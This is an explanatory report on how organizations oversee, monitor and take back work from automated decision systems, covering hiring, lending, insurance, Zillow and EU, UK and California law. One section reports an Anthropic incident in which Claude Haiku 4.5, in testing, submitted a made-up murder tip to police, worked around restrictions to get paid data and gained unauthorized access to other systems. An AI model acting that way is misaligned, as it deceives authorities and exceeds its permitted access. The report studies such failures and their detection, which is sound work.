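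Together, the traders and the system could outperform either one trading alone. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison over about five months, so changes in the market may explain part of the gain. One of the researchers also worked for the firm as a trader. Trading suits this kind of learning unusually well because the firm could score every trade against a benchmark price, while a lender may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid.

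Before the system started, the traders cut its choices to 22 programs and barred some of those in market conditions where they thought success unlikely. They reasonably wanted to avoid wasting money on bad options, but this also meant that the system's results could never show that the traders were wrong about the options they had excluded.

### A hiring system meant to do without experts

Over two years of fieldwork, Elmira van den Broek and colleagues watched developers build a hiring system for a large international company. The developers wanted the system to learn from data what makes a good employee, independently of the recruiters and managers who had always decided this. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an early account of the fieldwork, describes a consumer goods company it calls MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee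 positions.

Applicants played computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. The system compared each applicant with MultiCo's top performers and gave a match score out of 100. To build it, the company had 40 top performers and more than 350 trainee candidates play the games.

Experts' opinions were in the system from the beginning, because the company had identified its top performers from their appraisal scores. More expertise came back as people used it:

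- The human resources (HR) team kept a person in every step so that somebody could correct a decision. The system could also score recorded video interviews, but the team thought those scores unreliable and had people assess the videos.
- The team first rejected everyone below a fixed score. This didn't work for less popular programs, which had too few applicants to be so selective. Recruiters began to set different thresholds for different programs and to make exceptions for people who narrowly missed them.
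- Managers objected when the system rejected people they knew. A sales manager was furious at losing an intern who had done well in the job but scored 30%.
- Some managers worried about "cloning people" and deliberately looked for qualities the games did not measure.

The developers and the experts eventually arrived at a hybrid practice. The developers alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge from the system and including it, and the work made both groups reconsider the basis for what they believed. An early trial run had confirmed the HR team's concern that hiring was biased by showing that assessors tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The finding might not hold up, since there were only 40 top performers, but the company had apparently never checked before.

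For a time, MultiCo accidentally let one group of applicants move on to the next stage without passing through the system's filter. One of them was offered a job, although the system would have rejected him. The manager in charge of the data saw the lapse as contamination, while the HR team began to doubt the system. At a later meeting, they also learned that human assessors had turned down applicants with scores of 92%. The HR manager said that either the system or the assessors could be failing.

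MultiCo could not tell which, because a job offer shows only that the assessors liked the applicant, and this man declined his, so nobody found out how he would have performed. If the company had let a random group of applicants skip the filter and tracked how those it hired performed, it could have started to answer the question.

The company's hiring became less varied under the hybrid practice, even though experts had returned to the process. A summary in Business Report's *How AI hiring systems may be oversimplifying ‘fairness’* reports that over three years the company gradually narrowed its pool of candidates and had less flexibility in its decisions. The experts were mostly choosing among people the system had already let through.

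### Does AI make organizations less rational?

Jemielniak (2026), in *The Optimization Trap*, goes further than Balasubramanian and colleagues and argues that AI often makes an organization's decisions less rational even as its predictions improve. By rationality, Jemielniak means more than choosing the best means to a fixed end. An organization also has to notice when its categories no longer fit a case and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. Jemielniak thinks AI weakens these abilities in four ways:

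- It optimizes a measurable stand-in for the real goal.
- It encourages automation bias.
- It strips cases of their context. Automated welfare systems, for example, have refused people who clearly qualified but did not fit the system's categories.
- Its precise answers discourage people from questioning the premises behind them.

Jemielniak's best example of a bad proxy comes from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used American algorithm, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need for care, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

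Przegalinska (2026), in the published response *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealized version of human judgment, since human organizations suppress awkward questions too. Przegalinska cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, in which an organization's culture and routines kept people from recognizing that something was going wrong. Przegalinska also argues that a collection of failures can't establish a general claim about AI, since any technology has failures, and that the cost algorithm is a reason to choose better targets. Przegalinska regards whether organizations with AI question themselves more or less than those without it as an empirical question on which the evidence is mixed.

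Przegalinska is right about the comparison. Jemielniak says AI "frequently" lowers rationality but does not count how often it does, or how often people deciding alone do worse. The cost algorithm supplies some evidence for the other side. Jemielniak writes that its efficiency kept anyone from noticing the problem, but researchers did notice, because they could compare the score it gave each patient with how ill the patient was. If doctors had chosen the patients by personal judgment, the same bias would have been harder to measure. MultiCo likewise discovered its preference for extraverts only when it tried to automate hiring.

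Jemielniak's claim is still true in the narrower sense that accuracy figures can't show that a model has the wrong target. Someone has to check the target against another measure, and an organization that has replaced everyone who knows the work may have nobody who would think to do it.

### What a lender no longer finds out

The bank with the ten loan officers shows how the loss can arise even when the target is right. All the numbers here are invented. The bank makes one-year loans, earning $1,000 on each loan repaid and losing $9,000 on each default. Lending to a group is therefore profitable if fewer than 10% of its members default.

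Every year 500 seasonal workers apply to the bank for loans, and its officers used to approve about ten of them. The bank's data contain 20 such loans, three of which defaulted. The model therefore estimates a default rate of 15% and refuses all 500 applicants.

Suppose the true default rate is 6%, and the first 20 borrowers defaulted more often by chance. A loan to a seasonal worker then earns $400 on average (0.94 × $1,000 − 0.06 × $9,000), and refusing all 500 costs the bank $200,000 a year. The bank can't discover this because it makes no more loans to seasonal workers, so the estimate stays at 15% however often engineers retrain the model. The model's record on the loans it approves may still be excellent.

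The officers would eventually have corrected the mistake. After five more years at ten loans a year, the bank would have had about six defaults in 70 loans, or 8.6%, and a reason to lend more. But correcting the mistake this way is slow, and it works only if somebody adds up the results. The officers also picked their ten borrowers by instinct, so their success might have reflected good picking, in which case it would be little evidence about the other 490.

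### Experiments to replace the lost variety

The bank can find the answer faster with a deliberate experiment. It could hold a lottery among the 500 applicants and lend to 100 of them for one year. Because the 100 are chosen at random, they are a fair sample of the group.

| True default rate | Result of 100 test loans | Result of lending to all 500 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | +$40,000 | +$200,000 |
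| 15% | −$50,000 | −$250,000 |

If the bank then opens lending to the whole group only when fewer than ten of the 100 default, it has less than a one in ten chance of drawing the wrong conclusion, whichever default rate is true. The test is worth running even if the bank thinks the model is probably right. If we count only one year of later lending and ignore the small risk of a wrong conclusion, the bank can expect to make money from the test as long as the chance that the true rate is 6% is above about 17%.

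The bank could also build exploration into the model. Danielle Li, an MIT professor who studies algorithmic hiring, argued in Axios' *When robots are recruiters* (2020) that using AI to recruit is not inherently bad and that the important thing is to use the right kind of algorithm. One kind scores groups more favorably when it has little data on them. With only 20 loans, the estimated default rate of 15% for seasonal workers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the model subtracts one standard error, it treats them as having a 7% default rate and approves them. If they continue to default at 15%, the standard error falls below 5 points after about 30 more loans, and the model starts refusing them again. This costs less than the lottery when the group is a bad risk, but it is harder to explain to a regulator or a refused applicant.

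Experiments replace only some of what the officers contributed. A lottery can show that seasonal workers repay, but an officer who talks to them may learn why, such as that most have a contract for the next season. The bank could then ask every applicant about contracts. It could not have found this question by using the model, because the application form never included it. It would make sense to have an officer interview some of the borrowers in the test, including those who default.

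People can also look for good candidates that a model has missed. *Practical tips for AI development*, by researchers at VU Amsterdam, describes a recruiting project in which a complex matching algorithm failed because it did not fit how the recruiters worked. A simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded.

A bank can keep its test loans small to limit the harm, since a default also hurts the borrower. Some decisions are too dangerous to randomize at all. A hospital can't send home a random sample of patients with suspicious X-rays, but it can have a radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classified as normal. This tests the software without withholding care from anyone.

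Experiments also need protection inside the organization. If the model was right about the seasonal workers, the bank's test will produce about 15 defaults in 100 loans, and these will look like mistakes in the monthly figures. A manager whose bonus depends on the default rate has an incentive to cancel the test. The bank should therefore give the test its own budget and keep its losses out of that manager's results.

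## How can an organization notice that a system is failing and take the work back?

A bank that lends to a few applicants its model would refuse may find that the model was wrong from the start. A model can also be accurate when the bank installs it and become inaccurate later, even though the software still runs normally. The bank then has to notice the change and have another way to make the decisions.

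### Why failures stay hidden

Drift in the cases or their surroundings can make a trained model less accurate even if nobody alters it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists causes in hospitals, including new patients, new devices, and changes in clinical practice or in how common a disease is.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate drift, the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital opens a children's ward and software fitted to adult X-rays starts receiving children's X-rays. In concept drift, the cases look the same but the right answer changes. For example, a photograph of a dented car door stopped being good evidence of a dent once anyone could generate such a picture on a computer.

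Ordinary software often fails visibly, by crashing or slowing down. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a machine-learning model's performance can decline while the usual measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. The technicians who keep the software running may therefore see no sign of trouble.

The outcome of a decision may also arrive late. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve 1,000 one-year loans a month, and borrowers who default typically do so in the ninth month. If the model begins to fail in January, the lender will have made about 9,000 loans before the losses become obvious. Missed first payments would give an earlier but less reliable warning, because some borrowers who miss one recover and others pay for months before they default.

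Some outcomes stay unknown unless the organization takes steps to learn them. An insurer that pays a fraudulent claim usually doesn't find out, but it could by investigating a sample of past claims. A lender can't investigate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it needs test loans like those described earlier.

### How accuracy can look steady while it falls

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software pays 9,000 automatically and sends the 1,000 most suspicious to investigators, who determine whether each is fraudulent. Nobody examines the automatically paid claims. Then some customers begin submitting computer-generated photographs that the software can't tell from real ones.

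| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims among the 1,000 investigated | 800 | 800 |
| Fraudulent claims among the 9,000 paid | 90 | 450 |
| Accuracy on claims that somebody checks | 80% | 80% |
| True accuracy on all claims | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| Share of all fraud that the software catches | 90% | 64% |

The insurer's own figures show no change, although it now pays five times as many fraudulent claims. More investigators wouldn't help if they only worked through the flagged claims faster.

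A random audit of the paid claims would expose the problem. An investigator who checks 200 of them each month should expect to find about two frauds before the change and about ten after it. At ten claims a day, this is a full-time job for one person. The sample has to be random because investigators who choose which claims to recheck will probably choose the ones that look odd, and the new frauds look ordinary.

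The investigator also needs better evidence than the software had, because a generated photograph may fool a person too. The audit might include a call to the garage or a visit to see the car, which the insurer can afford for 200 claims but not for every claim.

Auditors should reach their own answer before they see the system's. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on software that drafts notes of medical consultations, recommends that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the software's. Comparing the two can reveal omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent note. The method is untested, but a comparison of this kind would have exposed the failing AI in the heart-sound study.

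### What automatic monitoring can detect

Software can watch for drift without anybody who understands insurance or medicine. It compares recent inputs, or the scores the model gives them, with those from the period when the model was working well. Lenders often use the population stability index for this. They sort scores into bands and add up, over all the bands,

*(a − b) × ln(a/b)*

where *b* is the share of cases that used to fall in the band and *a* is the share that falls in it now. If the shares in three bands go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large shift.

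An index like this would probably detect the children's X-rays. It would also pick up technical faults, such as a form that has started recording monthly income when the model takes annual income. But a large shift doesn't always mean lower accuracy, so somebody has to find out whether it matters. The index could stay at zero for the insurer's generated photographs, because the software gives them the same scores as real ones.

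Monitoring is also only as reliable as the answers used to judge the system. If a hospital measures its X-ray software against radiologists' signed reports, and the radiologists come to accept whatever the software suggests, agreement rises and the software appears to be improving. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the rate at which reviewers override the system among the things to track, but a fall in that rate may mean either that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking it.

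Automatic monitoring also cannot detect that a system has the wrong target, such as predicting patients' costs instead of their need for care. Someone with domain knowledge has to recognize that low spending on a patient can mean poor access to care.

More measures also bring more false alarms. If software runs 50 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of going off for no reason, staff will get a false alarm every other day on average and will probably learn to ignore the alarms. Research offers little help in choosing which alarms to act on. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of other reviews, calls for studies of which measures should trigger action and of how to audit a system when outcomes are late or scarce.

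### Who watches after launch?

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organizations can put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in machine-learning systems. They found many tools, including drift monitors, audit logs and gates that block a new version of a model if it fails a test. But many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic use over time. The tools also seldom connected a warning to a person responsible for acting on it. Gates don't prevent drift, because it affects the version already in use.

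The two people who screened studies for the review often disagreed about which to include. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement on the full texts was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another team might have chosen a rather different set of studies, so the review is better evidence of a general gap than of how common any one tool is.

Hospitals seem to have a similar gap. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which goes further than the finding supports. The studies may have left out what hospitals did after launch, and doctors may report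 problems informally. Still, if these hospitals had a formal mechanism, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have mentioned it.

### Zillow's houses

The American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on decisions whose results it learned only months later. In 2018 it began buying houses, making light repairs and reselling them. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast what a house would sell for three to six months later. In early 2021 it began using the Zestimate, the price estimate its software already published, as its opening cash offer for some houses.

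Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 from July to September 2021, according to its quarterly results. For every house whose selling price it learned, it bought about three at prices it couldn't yet check. House prices had risen very fast that spring and were now rising more slowly. On October 18 Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a lack of capacity to process and renovate houses. On November 2 it announced that it would close its home-buying business.

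Zillow wrote down its houses by $304 million for that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought, and planned to cut about 25% of its staff. In all of 2021, the house-buying business lost $881 million before tax. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

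Zillow also employed people to check prices. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that managers, anxious to catch up with a rival, had raised the firm's offers and limited its pricing experts' ability to question the model's figures. If the report is right, the model was only part of the problem, since managers had chosen to pay more and had weakened the main check on the price.

We can't tell whether the experts would have set better prices, but their disagreements with the model could have been useful even if they were no more accurate. An expert can give an opinion on the day of the offer, months before the sale. If the experts had started to think that most offers were too high, Zillow would have had a reason to slow down and investigate while it owned far fewer houses.

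Zillow's rival Opendoor bought houses in the same market and did not have to close in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's own choices mattered. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened, which gives some support to Barton's explanation that prices are hard to forecast.

### A false tip to the police

The second case involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. On July 18, 2026, during internal testing, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form without giving a name or contact details. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

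CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police learned of this on October 7, almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam label prevented harm, but it also made the police less likely to notice the tip and complain to Anthropic.

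Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to get data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

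Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic also thought that clearer instructions about which sites and actions were allowed might have prevented some of the failures, but it did not consider this a complete solution because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

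Searching old records can miss failures. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had left out a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

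An insurer's audit could fail in the same way. If claims made by telephone go into a separate database, a random sample of the main database will never include them, however large the sample is. Before drawing a sample, somebody has to check that the list it comes from contains every decision the system has made.

### Keeping the organization in the loop

In each of these cases, the person in the best position to notice a failure might not have been the one using the system. Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, argue that it isn't enough to put a human in the loop, because the organization around that person has to be in the loop too. They developed the idea from two cases of predictive maintenance, in which software uses data from machines to predict when a part will need attention, and then applied it to medical imaging. They describe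 four loops. A factory with a pump shows how they differ:

- Using the AI: a technician gets a warning about the pump and decides whether to act on it.
- Customizing the AI: specialists change the warning threshold or retrain the model after too many false alarms.
- Doing the original task: the technician opens the pump, sees whether the bearing is worn, and repairs it.
- Dealing with changes in context: the factory starts to pump a thicker liquid, so the model's idea of normal vibration is out of date.

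The people running each loop have to share information with the others. The wear on the bearing is the best evidence of whether the warning was right, but the model's developers get it only if the technician records it and somebody sends it on. The production manager knows about the thicker liquid weeks in advance, before any drift monitor could detect it, but may not know that the model depends on the liquid's thickness. A monthly meeting between the two departments could be more useful than another statistical test.

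This account of where knowledge about failures comes from is persuasive, but two cases can't show that organizations with all four loops discover failures sooner. The loops also cost money. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, says that an organization can instead use only systems of proven reliability, or use less reliable ones under strict human oversight. The first option reduces spending on oversight, but some oversight is still needed because drift can make a proven system unreliable.

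### Limiting what a model may do

An organization can also reduce the harm from failures it hasn't noticed. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Asatiani and colleagues studied the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that registers companies and handles their filings. The agency wanted to use models whose reasoning nobody could explain, so it "enveloped" them, a term from robotics, where engineers fit a robot's surroundings to what the robot can do. The agency set clear boundaries for each model, chose its training data carefully, and controlled its inputs and what happened to its output.

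An agency could have a model check only whether a document has a signature. The agency could accept only scans of one standard form, have the model answer yes, no or unsure, and let a caseworker decide what to do about a missing signature. If the model fails, the agency knows which question the model got wrong and which documents were affected. A caseworker can also take over that one check much more easily than a model's judgment of a whole company.

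Asatiani and colleagues present the agency as a success, but it is a single case. Under such limits, a model that receives only one form can't detect that the company's other filings contradict that form. The limits don't prevent concept drift either, because a forged signature would still be within the model's boundaries.

### Taking the work back

The number of extra errors that a failure causes depends on how long it lasts:

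*extra errors = cases per month × rise in the error rate × (months to notice + months to act)*

The insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, so a rise of 3.6 percentage points in its error rate adds 360 errors a month. Errors continue at that rate until the insurer switches to another method, including while it decides what to do. If an audit catches the problem after one month and the switch takes a week, the total is about 450 extra errors. If nobody notices for a year, it is more than 4,300.

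The insurer should therefore choose a trigger before anything goes wrong, such as six or more frauds among the 200 audited claims. That many would rarely turn up at the old rate but usually would at the new one. (The section on withdrawing review in stages discusses sample sizes.) Without an agreed number, managers can dismiss a bad result as an unlucky month, especially if the system is saving them money.

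Somebody must have the authority to act on the trigger whenever the system runs, even at night or on holidays. Their bonus shouldn't depend on how many claims the software pays or houses it buys. They should also be able to stop one class of cases without stopping everything, because someone who can only shut down the whole system will hesitate to do so.

When an organization stops using a failing system, it needs people or some other way to do the work. The insurer handles 500 claims a day and has five investigators for the 50 that the software flags. It would need 45 more to process every claim by hand. Keeping them in reserve at $250 a day each would cost $11,250 every working day, or about $2.8 million a year.

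It would be much cheaper for the insurer to adopt a simple rule: pay claims for less than $500 unchecked while the software is off, and borrow ten people from other departments to help with the rest. Suppose that 350 of the 500 daily claims are below that limit, with an average of $300. If one in eight of them is fraudulent, the same share as among all claims, the insurer would lose about $13,000 a day, or $66,000 in a five-day stoppage. It would have to keep the rule secret, or the share of fraudulent claims would rise.

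Anthropic could turn off internet access at once because its tests could wait, but few hospitals can put off reading X-rays. A hospital could read the urgent films first and send others to an outside radiology service under a standing agreement, if the service has enough capacity when several hospitals lose the same software at once. Going back to an earlier version of the model is quicker, but it helps only if an update caused the failure. If the patients have changed, the earlier version will probably fail too.

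To take the work back, staff also need current instructions, access to the records and a screen where they can enter decisions themselves. At the accounting firm, nobody knew all the steps the old software had performed. Herrmann notes that managers' rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, so a fallback that exists only in a manual may not work. The insurer could test its fallback by switching the software off for one announced afternoon each quarter and counting how many claims its staff complete.

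Stopping the system doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. Zillow still had thousands of houses to sell after it stopped buying. Rechecking the 9,000 claims paid since the last clean audit would take one investigator 900 working days, so the insurer would have to start with the largest payments. A hospital could run a repaired model on its old films and have radiologists read those where the two versions' results differ. The insurer and the hospital both need records of which version made each decision and what information it received.

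The procedure should also set conditions for restarting the system, or the organization may restart it too early under pressure to clear the backlog. The insurer might run the repaired software silently alongside its staff for a month, then audit a random sample of the claims the software would have paid. It would let the software pay claims again only if the audit found fraud at no more than the old rate.

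## When does the law require a human, and who is responsible for the outcome?

An insurer that has audited its software and rehearsed its fallback still has two reasons to involve a human when it refuses a claim, even if the human doesn't make the decisions more accurate. The customer may want an explanation and a chance to argue, and somebody has to answer for any harm the refusal does. Both reasons appear among the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list, but they call for different arrangements.

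### Being heard and answering for harm

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, and she really is a bad risk. She still has an interest in knowing why, because the reason tells her whether to pay off a credit card or try another lender. She may also want to tell the bank something the form didn't ask about. Listening to her could make the decision more accurate, but her claim to be heard doesn't depend on that. Few people would accept a court that convicted defendants without hearing them, even if its predictions were very accurate.

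To hear an applicant's objection properly, a bank needs someone who can consider new information, give the real reasons for the decision and change it. The bank can let software refuse applications without a person reviewing them first, and then hear those who object, as long as waiting does them little harm. Hearing objections afterwards would not have worked in Michigan, where the state began taking money from people's wages before anyone had listened to them.

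Whoever answers for harm must be able to pay compensation and stop the harm from happening again, and an organization can do both. For example, a brewery can be liable for a contaminated bottle even if no employee inspected it. The need for accountability is therefore not in itself a reason to have a person approve each case.

### The EU's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person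 must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

An organization might try to avoid these duties by having software produce only a score for somebody else to act on. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

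The CJEU ruled that the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also worried that consumers would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

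The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when a hospital's own doctor signs the output of the hospital's own software. But under its reasoning, a purely formal signature is a poor defense. European data protection authorities had already advised that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". An EU insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, as Cigna's did in the United States, would find it very hard to show that people had made those decisions.

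In February 2025 the same court held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result, and that giving them a formula is not enough.

Hospitals face an extra restriction because Article 22 bars solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. It is less clear whether an automatic "normal" X-ray report counts as a decision, though it could well count if it ends the search for an illness.

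Article 22 was still in force unchanged in early December 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed rewording it as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, appears to restore the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, but that Parliament did not yet have one.

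### Britain's looser version

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

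A British bank no longer needs to show that a decision falls under one of three exceptions before letting software refuse a loan. It must tell applicants about these decisions, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A hospital has less freedom, because similar restrictions to the old ones still apply to significant decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data such as health records.

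Much now depends on whether a person's involvement is "meaningful". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. By that standard, a recruiter who sees rejected candidates only after the rejection emails have gone out is not meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count, which would give firms certainty but might let weak review qualify. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organizations were applying the idea inconsistently.

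### Capable supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It regulates systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing health insurance. It does not generally require a person to approve each case. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

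- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

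Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody has specified who the human in the loop is or how to do the job. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both loan officers and radiologists, but it makes the oversight duty easy to satisfy on paper.

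*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the burden of addressing automation bias on providers, because the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A developer can put a warning on every screen, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist has one minute or five to read a film. It is also hard for a regulator to verify that people are aware of the bias. The physicians in Qazi's first trial followed bad advice even after training in how to evaluate AI output.

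None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The duties probably won't apply at all to software that pays car-damage claims, because the Act's list covers life and health insurance but not car insurance.

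### California's rule for health insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software to help judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make each such decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

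An insurer can still approve treatment automatically, but the law requires human review where a mistake would deprive a patient of care. The reviewer must also consider particular evidence, so a doctor who signed a batch of refusals without opening the records would break this rule even if every refusal were correct. Because the law covers "other software" as well as AI, it would still apply to an insurer whose program, like Cigna's, only followed written rules.

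The law doesn't set a minimum time for review, and an insurer can still show the doctor the software's recommendation first. A doctor could glance at the record and agree. The rule provides some protection by making a qualified person responsible for the review, but that person may still miss an error.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with changes under negotiation | A permitted ground for automating, and human review on request |
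| UK Articles 22A–22D | In force since February 2026 | Human review on request, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Capable supervision, but usually no person for each case |
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A qualified person for each denial, delay or change |

A right to review on request helps only those who use it. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 200 claims a year, one in ten of those customers asks for a review, and reviewers correct three-quarters of the wrong refusals they review. The insurer then corrects 15 wrong refusals and leaves 185 in place. The customers who don't ask may be the ones with the least time or confidence. California's approach covers all 200, but if its reviewers override only 5% of the errors, they will correct ten, so neither kind of rule is always better.

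### Green's case against oversight laws

Ben Green thinks many such rules do harm because they make bad systems look safe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on controversial risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

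Green argues that none of the three approaches provides the protection it is meant to. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does little. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, but police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The documents did not define "meaningful" input. They suggested that reviewers should understand the algorithm, weigh all the evidence and be free to disagree, but Green found little sign that these conditions improve decisions or that people can meet them.

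Some official guidance goes further and treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. This could make decisions worse, since a good reviewer rarely overrides an accurate system. Green answers that a system needing many overrides should be improved or dropped.

The second part of the argument concerns what happens when people trust the safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court was concerned about the program's errors and its fairness to defendants, but relied on judges to use discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change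 any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's presence doesn't resolve the court's concerns.

Green would therefore require government agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, adding a human would not make the system acceptable. The agency would then publish the explanation, and could use the system only after public review and democratic approval.

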